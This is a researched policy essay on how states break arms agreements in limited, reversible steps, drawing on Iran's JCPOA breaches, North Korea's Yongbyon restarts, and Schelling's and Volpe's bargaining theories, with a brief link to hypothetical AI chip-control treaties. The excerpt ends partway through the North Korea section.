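# Slow, reversible steps after an arms agreement fails, and what they suggest about AI chip production

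## What does it mean to break an agreement in calibrated, reversible steps?

On 7 July 2019 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium past 3.67 per cent, a ceiling it had accepted four years earlier in an agreement with six world powers. The government's spokesman, Ali Rabiei, told a news conference that "today we will pass" the permitted level, according to DW's *Iran announces second breach of nuclear deal* (2019). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, confirmed the change on 8 July in a report that the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2019) quoted. Days before the announcement, President Hassan Rouhani had promised that Iran would return to full compliance on the day the other side did, according to Scroll.in's *Iran will exceed uranium enrichment limit on July 7, says President Hassan Rouhani*. Senior officials also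 said Iran would drop more commitments every 60 days unless the European governments acted, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner's *Iran Ratchets Up Tensions With Higher Enrichment, Draws Warnings* (2019).

The dispute was over sanctions. The United States had left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed those it had lifted. Iran wanted the European parties to make up for the losses, especially in oil and banking.

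In several arms-control disputes, a state has restarted forbidden work in announced, limited steps that it says it can undo, hoping to win concessions without provoking an attack. North Korea and Iran are the usual examples, though each may have been moving as fast as its engineers could manage rather than holding back by choice. The same doubt would apply to a state that left an AI compute agreement, a proposed kind of treaty that would limit artificial intelligence by counting, locating and restricting the advanced chips used to train and run it. No such agreement is known to be in force, so predictions of how a state would behave after leaving one have to rest on proposals, models and precedent.

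The phrase "calibrated, reversible step" joins two separate ideas. Noncompliance is calibrated when a state breaks an agreement's limits by a chosen amount that is less than it could manage. A step is reversible when the state can undo its physical effects at a known cost and in a known time, although its engineers keep whatever they learned. A breach can have either property without the other. If a state ran every centrifuge it owns at full speed, in front of the inspectors' cameras, and later diluted the whole product back to natural uranium, the breach would be reversible but not calibrated. If it instead erased one month of surveillance recordings, the breach would be small by most measures but irreversible, because later cooperation could not recover them.

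Iran's July 2019 step meets both definitions, at least for purity. Iran had enriched to 20 per cent before the 2015 deal, as the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* recounts, but this time it announced a level of 4.5 per cent. An Iranian official, Behrouz Kamalvandi, told reporters that Iran did not need 20 per cent for the moment and would make it if it wanted to. Purity is only one measure of speed, though, and it is harder to establish how many kilograms a month Iran could have produced.

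### The nuclear background

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) through linked chains of centrifuges called cascades. A power station can run on uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent.

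These percentages are misleading because most of the enrichment work is done at low concentrations. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 in roughly 140. At 3.67 per cent the ratio is one in 27, so the centrifuges have removed 113 unwanted atoms for each one they keep. Reaching 20 per cent, or one in five, removes another 22, and going from there to 90 per cent removes only about four more. Atom counts slightly overstate how much of the work comes early. By separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 3.67 per cent is a little under two thirds of the way to weapons grade, if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. At 20 per cent it is about 90 per cent of the way, a figure the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, also uses. Going from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent therefore does only a little of the remaining work,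 while going to 20 per cent does most of it.

The other route to a bomb uses plutonium made in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a state can extract from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. Reactors that use heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) suit this purpose because they can run on natural uranium, so the state doesn't need an enrichment plant. As originally designed, Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak would have made enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

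Enrichment halls and reprocessing plants, which make the material for nuclear weapons, take years to build and are hard to hide, whereas a weapon-design team can work in a few laboratories. Negotiators therefore mainly limit the material and the machines that make it. They measure safety as breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so. Full compliance with the 2015 deal kept Iran's breakout time at about twelve months. A state with enough material would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the metal and build a working device around it, and outsiders can only estimate how long that would take.

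Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check declared nuclear material. They operate at declared facilities, which are sites a state has reported to the inspectors. In 2015 Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared. Instruments on the enrichment lines measured the enrichment level in real time, so inspectors would learn quickly if it changed.

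Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactors and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring, in exchange for heavy fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that posed less of a proliferation risk. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and the oil shipments stopped.

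The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA; E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of that uranium to 300 kilograms (as UF6) for fifteen years. It also limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. In return, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3"), China, Russia and the United States, with the European Union, agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions.

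### Practices that look similar

A state sprints when it moves to the forbidden capability as fast as is technically possible, hoping to arrive before anyone responds. A state that takes calibrated steps wants others to respond with an offer. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of the state's top speed, which outsiders seldom have, and a state whose centrifuges keep breaking can look as if it is holding back. Iran's first departures from the JCPOA, announced in May 2019, were easier to judge. Just Security's *The Iran Nuclear Deal After Rouhani’s Announcement* compared Iran's decision to stop observing two stockpile limits, which it had not yet reached, with what it could have done that same day, such as expelling the inspectors. Iran also controlled how long it would take to cross the two limits.

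A slow breach need not be secret. Iran announced its July 2019 breach publicly beforehand and carried it out under safeguards. A calibrated breach is meant to put pressure on someone, so it fails if nobody notices it. However, openness at one plant is weak evidence about the rest of the country, since a government could use a declared facility to bargain while working secretly at another.

Formal withdrawal ends an obligation, while calibrated noncompliance leaves it in place. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing so. Iran, by contrast, did not abandon its nuclear deal when it exceeded the limits. The Iran Primer records that its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, even denied that Iran was in violation. His denial is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' measurements, but Iran could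 hardly have kept asking the Europeans to honour a deal it had declared dead.

Hedging is harder to distinguish from calibrated noncompliance. Latency is the ability to build a weapon that one has not built, and hedging means deliberately keeping that ability without deciding to use it. A state can hedge for decades without breaking any rule or demanding anything, whereas calibrated noncompliance comes with a demand. But the same enrichment program can serve both purposes. Every month of extra enrichment adds to latency whether or not the demand succeeds, and some ministers may want the sanctions lifted while others want the uranium.

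Salami tactics are small breaches that are meant to be permanent. From outside, the early ones look the same as calibrated noncompliance. Calibrated noncompliance differs in its promise to return to compliance, and the only full test of that promise is for the other side to meet the demand. Short of that, outsiders can ask whether the state has made a demand that someone could meet. Iran's first announcement was vague enough that Just Security could not tell whether Iran was offering a return to full compliance or only to refrain from worse breaches. Rouhani's promise in July was firmer about returning, but it required complete performance by the other side, which the Europeans could not deliver while American sanctions stood.

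### Hard cases

Some limited steps give engineers knowledge that they keep after the step is reversed. From September 2019 Iran installed and ran more advanced centrifuges than the JCPOA allowed. It could fairly easily dismantle them and put them back under seal, but its engineers would still know how they had performed. The Arms Control Association expected this knowledge to have only a slight effect on breakout time, since inspectors would notice at once if anyone took the machines out of storage. It was more concerned about uranium metal, which the core of a uranium weapon requires. In 2021 Iran made 2.42 kilograms of it from natural uranium, as part of a project to develop research-reactor fuel. The amount is trivial, and Iran could ship it abroad, but the experience would help if Iran ever decided to build a weapon. Both steps count as reversible by the definition above, because their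 physical effects can be undone. The label is not very informative for uranium metal, since Iran would keep almost everything it gained from the step. Diluting a stockpile of low-enriched uranium, by contrast, would undo most of the gain.

Restrictions on inspectors become harder to reverse the longer they last. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring that the JCPOA had added, while keeping the basic safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It also agreed to keep recording data and to hand over the recordings once the deal was restored and sanctions relief had come. On paper this was the easiest breach to reverse, since it would have taken only a letter to the IAEA. But if the suspension lasts too long, or if Iran stops recording or keeps the recordings, the IAEA may never be able to reconstruct what happened in the meantime. A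 breach that blinds the inspectors also removes the evidence that the other steps are limited, because outsiders rely on inspectors to measure them.

Reversing a step can also depend on another country. Iran could get its stockpile back under 300 kilograms by diluting the excess or sending it abroad. Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* reports that in May 2019 the United States announced it would no longer waive its sanctions on such transfers. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, blamed American sanctions for the growth of the stockpile. He was partly right, but Iran could still have diluted the material at home.

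The size of a breach also matters. By November 2021 Iran held about 2,182 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent, roughly eleven times the cap of 202 kilograms (counting only the uranium's mass), as well as 17.7 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. In February 2022 the Arms Control Association still thought that Iran could largely undo its breaches within three months, given the political will. The group wanted the deal restored, and nobody tested its estimate because the parties did not restore the deal. Even if the estimate was right, three months is reassuring only if the state does not use the material first. A stockpile that is easy to dilute can still cut breakout time to less than the time other governments need to react.

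Negotiators partly decide in advance how easily a party can undo its commitments. The 2015 agreement between the E3/EU+3 and Iran required Iran to remove the core vessel of the Arak reactor and fill its openings with concrete, but only to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. Iran could get the centrifuges back by breaking seals. But when Rouhani threatened in July 2019 to return Arak to a condition in which it could make plutonium, it was unclear how he would do it, and Just Security had already pointed this out in May.

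### The legal claim

Iran maintained that its steps were lawful. The general law on such steps is in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the United Nations' panel of international lawyers. Courts and arbitrators regularly rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. The articles recognise countermeasures, in which a state responds to another state's breach with an act that would normally break its own obligations, in order to bring the other state back into compliance. An unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, needs no such justification. A countermeasure also differs from ending a treaty over another state's serious breach, because it leaves the treaty in force.

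The Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* sets out conditions that almost describe calibrated, reversible steps. The responding state must aim to induce the other state to comply, not to punish it. It may suspend its obligations only temporarily and, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume them. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. Before acting, it must demand compliance, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. If it wrongly concludes that the other state broke the law, it is responsible for its own breach.

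The duty of reversibility is not strict. A state with a choice of lawful and effective measures should take one that it can undo, but the Commission accepted that some effects will outlast the dispute. Its example was a duty to notify others of an activity, since notice is useless once the activity has taken place. A lapse in nuclear monitoring is similar. Judges have said little about reversibility. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, a response to Hungary's breach of a treaty on a joint river project. The court held the diversion disproportionate, so it did not need to decide whether it was reversible.

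Iran announced its steps, kept them partial and offered to return to compliance, all of which fitted these conditions. Its choice of target fitted them less well. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong, and the state that had plainly abandoned the JCPOA was the United States. But Iran had made its promises to the other parties too, and enriching past 3.67 per cent broke those promises to all of them. To justify itself to the Europeans, Iran had to argue that they had also failed. That probably explains why Zarif, quoted by Crisis Group, described the steps on 7 July as "reversible only through E3 compliance".

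It is also unclear whether the law of countermeasures applies. The JCPOA describes what each side will do as "voluntary measures", and the United States regarded it as a political commitment. If that is right, Iran broke no legal duty under the plan by exceeding its limits, so it needed no legal excuse. This would not change its duties under its separate safeguards agreement. In practice, both sides based their arguments on the text of the plan.

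In paragraph 26, the American administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions it was lifting, and Iran stated that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Just Security called Iran's reliance on this paragraph a "non-frivolous" argument, though not a very strong one. The main difficulty is the phrase "Iran has stated", which gave the other parties notice of what Iran intended but arguably did not mean they agreed Iran would be entitled to do it. The looser wording also protected the United States in case it ever suspended sanctions relief for a good reason, such as Iranian cheating. By 2019, however, the United States had withdrawn completely while Iran was complying, which helps Iran's case but does not make the wording any stronger.

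Paragraph 36 set out a procedure for complaints. Any participant could take one to the Joint Commission, made up of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers could then have another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion alongside them or in their place. If the board was used, the commission had up to five more days to consider its opinion. Without extensions, the process took about 35 days. A participant that was still dissatisfied, and that deemed the matter "significant non-performance", could then stop performing some or all of its own commitments, notify the United Nations Security Council, or do both (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Notifying the Council was the more serious step. Under paragraph 37, the Council would vote on whether to continue the lifting of sanctions, and if it passed no such resolution within 30 days, the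 old United Nations sanctions would return unless it decided otherwise. Any permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

Zarif called the July step a remedy under paragraph 36 and said that Iran had exhausted its other options. European governments had set up INSTEX, a payment channel meant to keep trade going despite American sanctions, but Iranian officials dismissed it as ineffective. China blamed American pressure and stressed that Iran could reverse the step. The same day, a British spokesperson said in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's commitment to the nuclear deal* (2019) that Iran had broken the terms and must stop and reverse its steps. In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany rejected Iran's legal argument, saying that Iran had never triggered the paragraph 36 procedure.

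The wording of paragraph 36 favours Iran on substance, because the complaining party itself decides whether the other side's failure is significant. Iran's case is weaker on procedure, since general complaints about lost trade, even justified ones, are not obviously the same as a referral that starts the 15-day clock. If Iran did complete the procedure, paragraph 36 allowed it to go much further than it did. A participant could cease performing "in whole", and the paragraph does not require steps to be proportionate or reversible. Iran's own legal theory would have allowed it to enrich uranium to 20 per cent on the first day, so its reason for stopping at about 4.5 per cent must lie outside the text.

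## Why would a state move more slowly than it could?

One common answer is that a state can gain more by trading away a weapons programme than by building the weapons. If a government that wanted sanctions lifted tried to build a bomb as fast as it could, its rivals might decide that it would never give up the programme, or they might attack its nuclear plants while they still could. This argument combines an old theory of threats with a newer one about nuclear technology, and adds that moving too fast can ruin the chance of a deal.

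### Threats that begin with an action

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. To deter an enemy, a country can lay a minefield and wait, and the mines explode only if the enemy walks into them. To compel one, it usually has to start something unpleasant and keep it up until the other side gives way, because others may not believe a threat that it hasn't begun to carry out.

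A state that starts an action to make another state yield faces difficulties that a state relying on a minefield does not. It has to be able to bear the action itself for as long as the other side takes to yield. It needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can always put off its answer. The other side has to know what would satisfy the demand, and "go back" leaves unclear how far. It also has to believe that the pressure will end if it complies. Schelling called this assurance, and he thought that Western governments, which mostly practise deterrence, tend to forget it. A gunman who threatens to shoot if you take one more step gives you a choice only if you believe he won't shoot when you stop. So the action has to be one that "can be stopped or reversed when the enemy complies", or the enemy gains nothing by complying.

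Announced, limited breaches of an arms agreement fit this description well. The work is already under way, so the other side can't dismiss it as talk, and the state can continue for months and later dilute what it has made. The agreement also helps define how far the other side must go, because the state can ask for a return to terms that both sides once accepted. Schelling saw a further advantage in connecting the pressure to the demand. If the Soviet Union harassed airliners on their way to Berlin, the airline would understand that the Berlin flights were the problem, but if it harassed the same airline elsewhere, the airline would have to guess what it wanted. Breaking an agreement to get the other side back into it makes the demand clear in the same way.

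A reversible step commits a state to little, which makes it a weak way to put pressure on an adversary. Schelling's ideal compellent action was one that its author could not call off and that ended by itself as soon as the other side complied. He admitted that such actions are rare in international affairs. The American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 had some of the same quality. Once the Navy was in position, President Kennedy could hardly have let Soviet ships through without humiliation, and the Soviet government had about two days to decide whether to turn them round. Enrichment is nearly the opposite, because the state that runs the centrifuges can switch them off whenever it likes, whether or not anyone has met its demand. Schelling wrote that an "escape hatch" of this kind is useful if the attempt turns out to be a mistake but an embarrassment if the adversary knows it is there,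 and a state that keeps telling everyone its steps are reversible is telling its adversary too.

Political scientists make the same objection using theories of signaling. *Proliferation Persuasion*, Tristan Volpe's 2015 doctoral thesis on bargaining with nuclear technology, borrows from James Fearon the idea that a signal convinces either because sending it has already used up resources or because going back on it would be painful. Volpe applies this to promises of restraint, but it works for threats too. A state with working centrifuges can easily make a few hundred kilograms of low-enriched uranium and easily give them up. A bluffing government can do this almost as easily as one that means it, so its rivals learn little about whether the threat is real.

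Even if the engineering costs little, a state that breaks the limits can lose trade and foreign sympathy, and its leaders may lose support at home if they back down without gaining anything. Taking reversible steps also makes the state's threat to continue less credible but its promise to stop more credible. If it could not undo its steps, its rivals would have no reason to offer it anything for doing so. Volpe's theory is about how this trade-off changes as the programme grows.

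### Why a half-built programme may be worth more

In Volpe's theory, a weaker state threatens to build nuclear weapons, and a stronger country takes this seriously because even a few weapons would limit what the stronger country could do with its conventional forces. Volpe asks when the weaker state can get the most in return for promising not to build them, and he marks three points in a programme's growth. The threat becomes believable once the state can run an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It becomes severe when the state has enough material for one bomb, or could make that much quickly. After that, the state only has to build the weapon and put it into service.

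A state that cannot yet make fissile material has little to bargain with, and others can stop it fairly easily. In the mid-1970s South Korea feared that the United States was withdrawing its protection, and it signed contracts with France for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It had nothing running when American officials told it that going ahead would put the whole security relationship in doubt, and it cancelled the French contract.

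As a state's capability grows, its threat becomes easier to believe, but its promise to stop becomes harder to believe. A state that could make a bomb's worth of uranium in a few weeks could cheat before anyone reacted, so its rivals will want it to dismantle machines and admit more inspectors before they offer anything in return. As the programme matures, it also becomes more valuable to people inside the state, which makes it harder for any leader to give up. Volpe (2017) concludes in *Atomic Leverage* that leverage is greatest soon after a state becomes able to make fissile material, which he calls the "sweet spot". In an interview for the NPS Foundation's *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he described leverage as an upside-down "U", low when a state has very little capability and low again when it has a great deal.

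Volpe's thesis lists seven governments that tied their nuclear future to a demand: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Japan is his clearest success. In the 1960s it linked its nuclear choices to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then governed, and Prime Minister Sato did so privately to avoid damaging the alliance. Later, Japan's promise not to build weapons was easy to believe, partly because its power industry depended on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. But Italy, West Germany, Japan and Pakistan were American allies or partners with little reason to fear that the United States would bomb them, so their experience is a weak guide to what North Korea, Libya or Iran could expect. The seven cases also cannot show how often a slow programme is meant for bargaining, because Volpe left out states that made no such demand, including Iraq, Argentina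 and Brazil. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Volpe accepts that the attempt failed for many states.

Volpe's theory only partly fits a state that is leaving an agreement. Such a state is usually restarting plants it has run before, so its threat to make fissile material is believable from the first day. Further steps add little to the threat and make the promise harder to accept, so on Volpe's reasoning the state should restart a little and stop there. A state that could not yet make fissile material would do better to hurry until it could, and then pause. The theory is about where to stop and has only indirect implications for how fast to go.

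Reputation is a further difficulty. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2026) argues that states that deter others with the mere ability to build a weapon also need to reassure others that they are not bent on arming. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed, partly because few foreign observers suspect them of running a weapons programme. A state that has just broken an arms agreement starts under suspicion of arming.

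Small steps can also fail because people get used to them. Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. This gradual acceptance suits a state that wants the capability, but not one that wants a concession. Once other governments have got used to uranium at 4.5 per cent, more of it alarms them less, and the state has to enrich to a higher level to get the same attention. That takes it past the point where its promise to stop is easiest to believe. Its own officials also get used to the new level and may come to treat it as the minimum they should keep.

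Iran's warning that it would drop more commitments every 60 days gave the other parties some reason to think about the next step as well as the last one. But rivals can also lose patience without warning, so a state that moves in small steps may not know which one will lead to bombing. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had taken such steps in Cuba for a long time before it found out how much the United States would tolerate.

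### Speed and the risk of attack

Other states need time, called the response window, to detect a breach, agree on what to do and act before it becomes decisive. Sanctions and negotiations can take years to work, while an air strike can take much less time. If a state moves as fast as it can, governments that would have preferred to negotiate may find that only force could work in time. If it moves slowly, they can try sanctions and negotiations first. Schelling made a related point about surprise attack, that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming whatever he does has more reason to strike first.

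Schelling also thought slow pressure was less likely to provoke violence. A landlord who wants a tenant out does better to cut off the water and electricity than to drag him into the street. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes, and France said it would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, which it did without a fight.

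Truman's pressure, however, hurt the French army more each day. Uranium in a monitored store hurts nobody until someone makes a bomb from it, so the pressure depends entirely on what rivals expect to happen later. A rival that thinks it has plenty of time can wait. Schelling wrote of compellence, "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." Waiting may even be the rival's better policy if sanctions do more damage to the state each month than the extra uranium does to its rivals. A state that goes slowly enough to be safe from attack may therefore be going too slowly for anyone to offer it anything to stop. It has to guess what pace will worry its rivals without panicking them.

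Going slowly is not obviously safer. Volpe cites research by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann which found that military strikes achieve most before a programme can make fissile material. Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fit that pattern. A state that builds its first plant slowly is vulnerable to such strikes for longer. Volpe also notes that leaders who could make a bomb's worth of material very quickly may hope to finish a weapon before anyone else can retaliate.

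The danger of a sprint therefore depends on how long the state needs to finish, compared with how long its rivals need to notice, decide and strike. If a sprint takes a year and the rivals need a month, sprinting is probably the most dangerous thing the state can do. If it takes two weeks, the state may finish before they strike. Iran's twelve-month breakout time under the 2015 deal made it very risky to sprint while still in the deal.

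Leaders who expect a war anyway have less reason to be careful. In 1990, just before the war over Kuwait, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to make a single nuclear weapon. Volpe treats him as wanting the weapon itself rather than using it to bargain.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an agreement has collapsed and a state's plants are still frozen. The state can leave them frozen, restart them in steps, or sprint. Its government values a concession, such as an end to sanctions, at 10, a finished weapons capability at 20, a partial capability at 4, no change at 0, and being attacked at −30. The expected value of each choice is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability under that choice.

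| Choice | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay frozen | 5% concession, 95% no change | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| Step | 40% concession, 10% attack, 50% partial capability | 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 |
| Sprint | 50% attack, 50% finished capability | −15 + 10 = −5 |

Stepping is the best choice here, even though the government would like a finished capability more than any other outcome. This result depends heavily on the chance, *p*, that a sprint brings an attack. A sprint is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 20 − 50*p*, which is more than the 3 that stepping is worth whenever *p* is below 0.34. A government that raised its estimate of *p* from 33 to 35 per cent would therefore switch from sprinting to stepping. No government can estimate that chance so precisely, so two governments in the same position could easily choose differently, both with good reasons.

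Stepping also has to be fairly safe to be worthwhile. Suppose the rivals react more sharply than expected, so that the chance of an attack on a stepping state is 18 per cent and the chance of ending up with a partial capability falls to 42 per cent. Stepping is then worth about 0.3, and the state would do better to stay frozen.

A bigger problem for the bargaining argument is that this state would take small steps even if nobody ever offered it a concession. If the 40 per cent chance of a concession is added to the chance of a partial capability instead, stepping is worth 3.6 − 3, or 0.6, which is still slightly better than staying frozen. Small steps therefore do not prove that a state wants a deal. They do not rule out a later sprint either, because a state with a partial capability has less distance left to cover, which gives its rivals less time to stop it. If that cut the chance of an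 attack to 30 per cent, a sprint from there would be worth 5, compared with 4 for staying put.

### Four explanations of a slow restart

A state may be holding back to gain leverage. If so, it could go faster, and outsiders should be able to find signs of this, such as working centrifuges left switched off or spent fuel left in storage. We would also expect it to announce its steps along with a demand that someone could meet, and to let inspectors stay, since its rivals can learn from their reports that the threat is real and limited. It should prefer steps that are easy to see and undo, slow or stop when the other side makes a serious offer, and speed up when talks fail. Above all, it should reverse its steps if the other side meets its demand.

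A state that fears attack may look much the same for a while. It wants the capability but goes slowly because it thinks going faster would get its plants bombed. Its pace should follow the military danger, slowing when a rival moves forces nearby and speeding up when that rival is busy with a war elsewhere. It should stop just short of any threshold that a rival has named as a reason to strike. It should also protect its plants by putting them underground, spreading out its equipment and buying air defences. A state that wants to reassure its rivals has some reason to leave its plants exposed. Volpe argues that this can make a promise of restraint more believable, because the state would lose the plants if it broke its word.

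Some states are going as fast as they can. Centrifuges break, reactors need repairs, and parts are hard to buy under sanctions. Volpe notes that Japan took eight years to bring its first centrifuge plant into operation with foreign help, while Iran took seventeen under stricter export controls. He also draws on Jacques Hymans, who blames bad management for many slow programmes, and Alexander Montgomery, who stresses how hard it is to acquire practical knowledge of running such plants. If limits like these explain the pace, the state should be using nearly all its working equipment and missing its own targets. Its output should rise when it gets new equipment or solves a technical problem, regardless of diplomacy. A restarted plant can usually be compared with its own earlier rate. If it runs well below that rate, the state either cannot match it or does not want to, and the plant's condition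 is the best clue to which.

A state may also move slowly without anyone having chosen the pace. Schelling warned against treating a government as one person, because its decisions depend on who has authority and which factions are gaining ground. Volpe's thesis describes years when factional competition in Tehran made it hard for Iran to keep its promises. Where leaders disagree, we would expect officials to contradict each other in public, work to start and stop with no obvious cause abroad, and the pace to change after elections, dismissals or new laws. One part of the government might accept an offer that another part then blocks. The state's own negotiators might even learn of a step from the newspapers.

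More than one of these explanations can be true of the same programme. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) separates governments that choose to bargain with their nuclear programmes from those that outside pressure or technical problems push into it. It quotes a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators, who described the country's approach after inspectors learned of its secret work as "turning threats into opportunities". A government pushed into bargaining is still bargaining in earnest, but it may already be moving as fast as it can. Announcements and demands therefore show that a state wants something, but they are poor evidence that it could have gone faster, because a government that cannot go faster has good reason to claim that it chose not to.

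Idle machines are better evidence, if inspectors have seen them and know that they work. They count strongly against technical limits, but a frightened or divided government might also leave machines idle. To separate leverage from fear, outsiders can look at what happens when only the offer or only the danger of attack changes. A good offer should slow down a state that is bargaining much more than one that is only afraid. A fall in the danger of attack should speed up a frightened state, but it gives a bargaining state no particular reason to change its pace. However, rivals often send warships and negotiators in the same month, and if the state then slows down, either fear or bargaining could explain it.

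## Did North Korea restart Yongbyon more slowly than it could have?

In 1994 North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. A small reactor there makes roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb. The site also has a reprocessing plant and a plant that makes new fuel rods. Outsiders have rough estimates of how fast each can work, so they can compare when North Korea took a step with the earliest it could have done so.

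North Korea seems to have worked about as fast as its equipment allowed in 2003, but in 2008 it held back and then reversed what it had done. Much of the evidence comes from the American plutonium specialist Siegfried Hecker, who visited the site several times. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004), he told the United States Senate which plants were running and whether fuel was missing. For the months when no foreigners were present, the dates come mostly from North Korean officials, who did not always agree with one another.

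### 1993–94: fast unloading, then a long halt

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Earlier that year the IAEA had asked to inspect two suspected waste storage sites near the reprocessing plant. Jon Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) explains that the waste could have helped to show how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The treaty required three months' notice, so the withdrawal could not take effect before 12 June. According to Paul Kerr's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before that deadline, after reaching an agreement with the United States.

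North Korea gave up very little by halting its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993 with one day of notice left. When it left in January 2003, it argued that it had already served the rest of the notice period and could therefore leave the next day. The IAEA disagreed, but judging by this argument, North Korea thought it had kept most of its original threat.

By contrast, North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly and in a way that could not be undone. It began in May 1994, and within weeks its workers had taken out about 8,000 spent fuel rods. IAEA inspectors had wanted to choose certain rods to measure, because a rod's radiation and position in the core help to show how long it has been there. The measurements could have revealed whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load of fuel, perhaps during a 100-day shutdown in 1989. The workers didn't let the inspectors choose, and because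 nobody could put the rods back in order afterwards, that evidence was permanently lost. The unloading was also faster than the one that began in December 2007 under American supervision, when North Korea started at 80 rods a day, a rate that would have taken 100 days.

North Korea then did not reprocess the fuel for eight years. The rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs, and the reprocessing plant had already handled a trial batch in 1990. Once the fuel had cooled for some months, extracting all the plutonium would have taken about half a year, based on the capacity North Korean engineers later reported. Instead, the government signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994 and let American contractors seal the rods in 400 steel cans under IAEA monitoring.

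Leon Sigal, who studied the negotiations at the Social Science Research Council in New York, treats this halt as strong evidence that North Korea wanted a deal. He points out in *North Korea Is No Iraq* that the country could have unloaded the reactor at any time from 1991, reprocessed the fuel, refuelled, and finished two larger reactors. He estimates that it could have had enough plutonium for more than 100 weapons by 2002.

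Most of that total would have come from the two larger reactors. Yongbyon's managers told Hecker that the one closer to completion had been within a year of being finished in 1994, while Wolfsthal put both several years away. The small reactor alone would have added about 48 kilograms over eight years. With the stored fuel, that makes roughly 75 kilograms, or fifteen bombs at Wolfsthal's figure of 5 kilograms each. That is still a lot to give up for a government that only wanted to arm.

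The halt is better evidence of how fast North Korea moved than of why. It stopped while the United States was planning air strikes on Yongbyon, and it then received 500,000 tonnes of oil a year for leaving the plants idle. Either fear of the strikes or the oil could explain why it did nothing with the reactor fuel.

A smaller dispute in 1998 followed a similar course. North Korea had complained for a year that the United States was not meeting its commitments. In April it stopped canning the fuel and threatened to open the reactor for maintenance. It did not resume reprocessing, and the canning went ahead once American diplomats re-engaged. But American intelligence dated the first signs of a uranium-enrichment effort to the same year, and that effort could not serve as a bargaining step while it was secret.

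### 2002–03: close to full speed

The Agreed Framework collapsed over that enrichment programme, and the last shipment of fuel oil arrived on 18 November 2002. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the frozen plants and asked the agency to remove its seals. Kerr reported in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* that North Korea cut the seals and disrupted the cameras itself between 22 and 24 December. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on the 31st. On 10 January it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day.

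North Korea announced these steps in advance and offered to undo them. Its first statement made any "refreeze" depend on the attitude of the United States. It also asked the IAEA twice to remove the seals before cutting them itself. Those requests took up ten days, and the inspectors were gone less than three weeks after the first letter. A government that wanted to alarm its rivals gradually could have restarted the reactor in front of the IAEA's cameras and saved the threat to expel the inspectors for later.

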